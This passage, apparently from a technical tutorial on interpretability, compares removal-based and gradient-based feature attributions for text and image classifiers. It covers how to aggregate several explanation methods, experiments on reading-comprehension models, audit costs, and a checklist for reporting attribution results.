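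In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) tried to make explanations simpler and less sensitive to small changes in the input. To reduce sensitivity, they combined an input's Shapley values with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. An explanation can be simple and stable but still wrong. Their approach also averages one method over similar inputs, so it doesn't resolve a conflict between two methods.

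The best evidence against plain averaging comes from Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They blurred a random fifth of an image and compared the change in the classifier's output with the sum of the scores in that area. The average squared difference between the two is called infidelity, and lower is better. For each image, they chose weights for averaging seven methods by minimizing infidelity on 50 random areas, then tested those weights on 200 new ones.

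| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, though only very slightly on two of them. The best single method varied by network, so averaging is reasonable for someone who can't test which is best. Choosing the weights for each image worked better, and on ResNet18 it still did when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of blurring them.

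The weights are fitted to the result of a removal test, though, so they favour whatever predicts the effect of removal. Someone with enough compute for those runs could report the measured drops directly. Decker and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which would make "cheap" look like evidence for "negative". They acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods carries over to the average. For example, one-word removal and gradient × input both give "dull" a score of zero, so any weighted average of the two is also zero. All of these experiments used images, so how well averaging works for text classifiers is still unknown.

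Averaging can also hide the very difference that needs a follow-up. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, divides each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values before taking a weighted average. Applying this to the toy review's sentences, with equal weights for removal and gradient length, gives:

| Sentence | Removal | Gradient length | Average |
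|---|---|---|---|
| Not good. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dull script, dull ending. | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ticket was cheap. | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The last two sentences have the same average, but removing the "dull" sentence halves the score, while removing the "ticket" sentence raises it. The average doesn't show that one needs a test for redundancy and the other needs word swaps. Some schemes average ranks instead, which even puts the "ticket" sentence ahead, with a mean rank of 2.25 against 2.5 for the "dull" sentence.

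Near-identical methods make this worse because an average counts each one separately. LRP equals gradient × input in some networks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that a common form of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the input moves closer to the baseline. Averaging removal with three methods that all gave the values in the gradient-length column above would give the "ticket" sentence 0.33 and the "dull" sentence 0.08. Averaging within each family of methods first, then across families, avoids this overcounting.

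Newer schemes don't remove the basic difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, lists three. AGREE weights each method by its confidence. PASTA fits explanations to human preferences, so it aims at plausibility. PEAR trains the model to make the methods agree, so their agreement comes from the training.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) suggests combining the lists of top features rather than their scores. In its credit-risk data, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The union of two such lists is a good way to decide what to test, as long as each item is labeled with the method that selected it. The intersection is riskier because it would drop the "dull" sentence.

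Choosing better units sometimes makes averaging unnecessary. *GRANITE* (2026) reduces disagreement by dividing the range of possible inputs into parts where feature interactions have little influence. For a single text, one can merge words that interact and score them as one unit. For example, removal and integrated gradients disagree about "not", but both give "not good" a score of 3.

### Both methods on reading-comprehension models

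Ray Choudhury and colleagues used a similar workflow in their film-question experiment, which combined occlusion and integrated gradients with word swaps. The original and swapped questions differ only in the comparison word but have different answers, so that word must have influenced any model that answered both correctly.

Integrated gradients found the word more often than occlusion on the smallest model, where occlusion missed it in five sixths of cases. On RoBERTa-large, occlusion found it more often, and integrated gradients missed it in two thirds of cases. This is good evidence for running both methods, at least on models like these.

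A longer list also produces more false alarms. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues divided the words at random, occlusion scored one group significantly higher in 5.6% to 8.2% of cases, and integrated gradients did so in 5.2% to 7.3%. Their significance test should produce about 5% by chance. Accepting a word when either method selects it could therefore give a false alarm rate of up to about 15%. For integrated gradients, the researchers reduced each word's vector to its length because the other two ways of summarising it produced false alarms in 11.3% to 28.9% of cases.

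The small model gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", and to 28% of the others. Those three words were the most common comparison words in its training data. This suggests a reason for occlusion's poor result that the researchers did not test. The model may treat a question without a comparison word as if it asked which came earlier. Masking "earlier" would then not change its answer, but replacing it with "later" would. Comparing the model's answers to the original, masked and swapped questions would test this.

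The same pattern appeared on questions that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. For the smallest model, integrated gradients picked out the relevant words in 83.3% of cases and occlusion in 33.3%. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 33.3% and 69.7%. These percentages are much less certain because the test used only 100 altered texts, and the smallest model answered fewer than thirty of them correctly.

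Even a correct explanation of these answers is little help in predicting how the model will handle new wording. RoBERTa-large's F1 score (here, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) fell from 98.9 to 77.2 when the researchers used comparison words that were absent from the training data. The model had relied on the right word, but it had partly learned particular words instead of how to compare dates.

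### Choosing by purpose and access

Running the classifier 81 times per text is impractical when auditing thousands of texts. For 25,000 reviews of 400 words, it would take about two million runs, while gradients would take as much computation as 75,000 runs. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, show how much one can learn from gradients alone. They took 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier had called negative, kept the five words with the largest gradient lengths in each, and used a program to sort the reviews into five groups with similar top words.

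One group, with 5% of the reviews, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. In this group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating such as "3/10", the shortcut mentioned earlier, compared with 12% in the best group produced from word counts without gradients. Integrated gradients did poorly at the same task.

The group included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings, mostly because the others had one digit or none among their top five words. So the method works well for finding a shortcut but not for counting the predictions that depend on it. Deleting the rating from all 245 reviews, or changing "3/10" to "8/10", measures the effect directly and takes 245 runs. Removing sentences from a random sample of reviews is also worthwhile, because gradients miss saturated evidence. This takes 4,200 runs for 200 reviews of 20 sentences each.

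Explaining one decision calls for the full working order, with region removal as the main result, because the person affected usually wants to know what the decision rested on. The audience also matters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed separate tests for three uses of an explanation. In the first, people saw the words highlighted for two classifiers and chose the more reasonable classifier. In the second, they saw only the evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class. In the third, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and chose the correct class. Signed drops and gradient × input can provide the evidence needed for the third use, but gradient length can't because it has no sign.

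Access to the model often determines which method can be used. If a hosted classifier returns only probabilities, only removal works. If it returns only a label, removal can still show which deletions change the label, but most drops in probability won't be visible.

One method is enough when it measures exactly what the user needs to know. Someone deciding which sentence to cut needs only removal. A developer looking for words whose replacement might change a label can use gradients to choose candidates, then run the classifier on the replacements. For a linear classifier, gradient × input gives the same scores as removing features by setting them to zero, so either method will do.

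### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution scores. It covers the score, its units, the baseline, the number of integration steps or samples, the random seeds, and whether the scores are signed, absolute or rescaled. It also includes a test in which researchers scramble the model's weights or the training labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it is not evidence of what this particular model learned. The checklist comes from one survey and is not an agreed standard, but most of the items take only a line or two to report.

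A comparison of removal with gradients should also state how many top regions it compared, what the controls showed and which disagreements remain. For the toy review, a sufficient report would be:

- **Score:** the logit for "negative", which is 4 for the full review.
- **Units:** sentences first, then single words, with signed drops and unsigned gradient lengths.
- **Operator:** zero vectors, with the results of any second operator listed separately.
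- **Baseline:** zeros for every word, which give a score of 0.
- **k:** the top two sentences, chosen before computing any scores.
- **Controls:** removing "not good" lowers the score by 3, and removing any of the six two-word stretches that don't overlap it never lowers the score.
- **Unresolved disagreement:** "ticket" has a gradient length of 5 and a drop of 0, and nobody has yet tried other words in its place.
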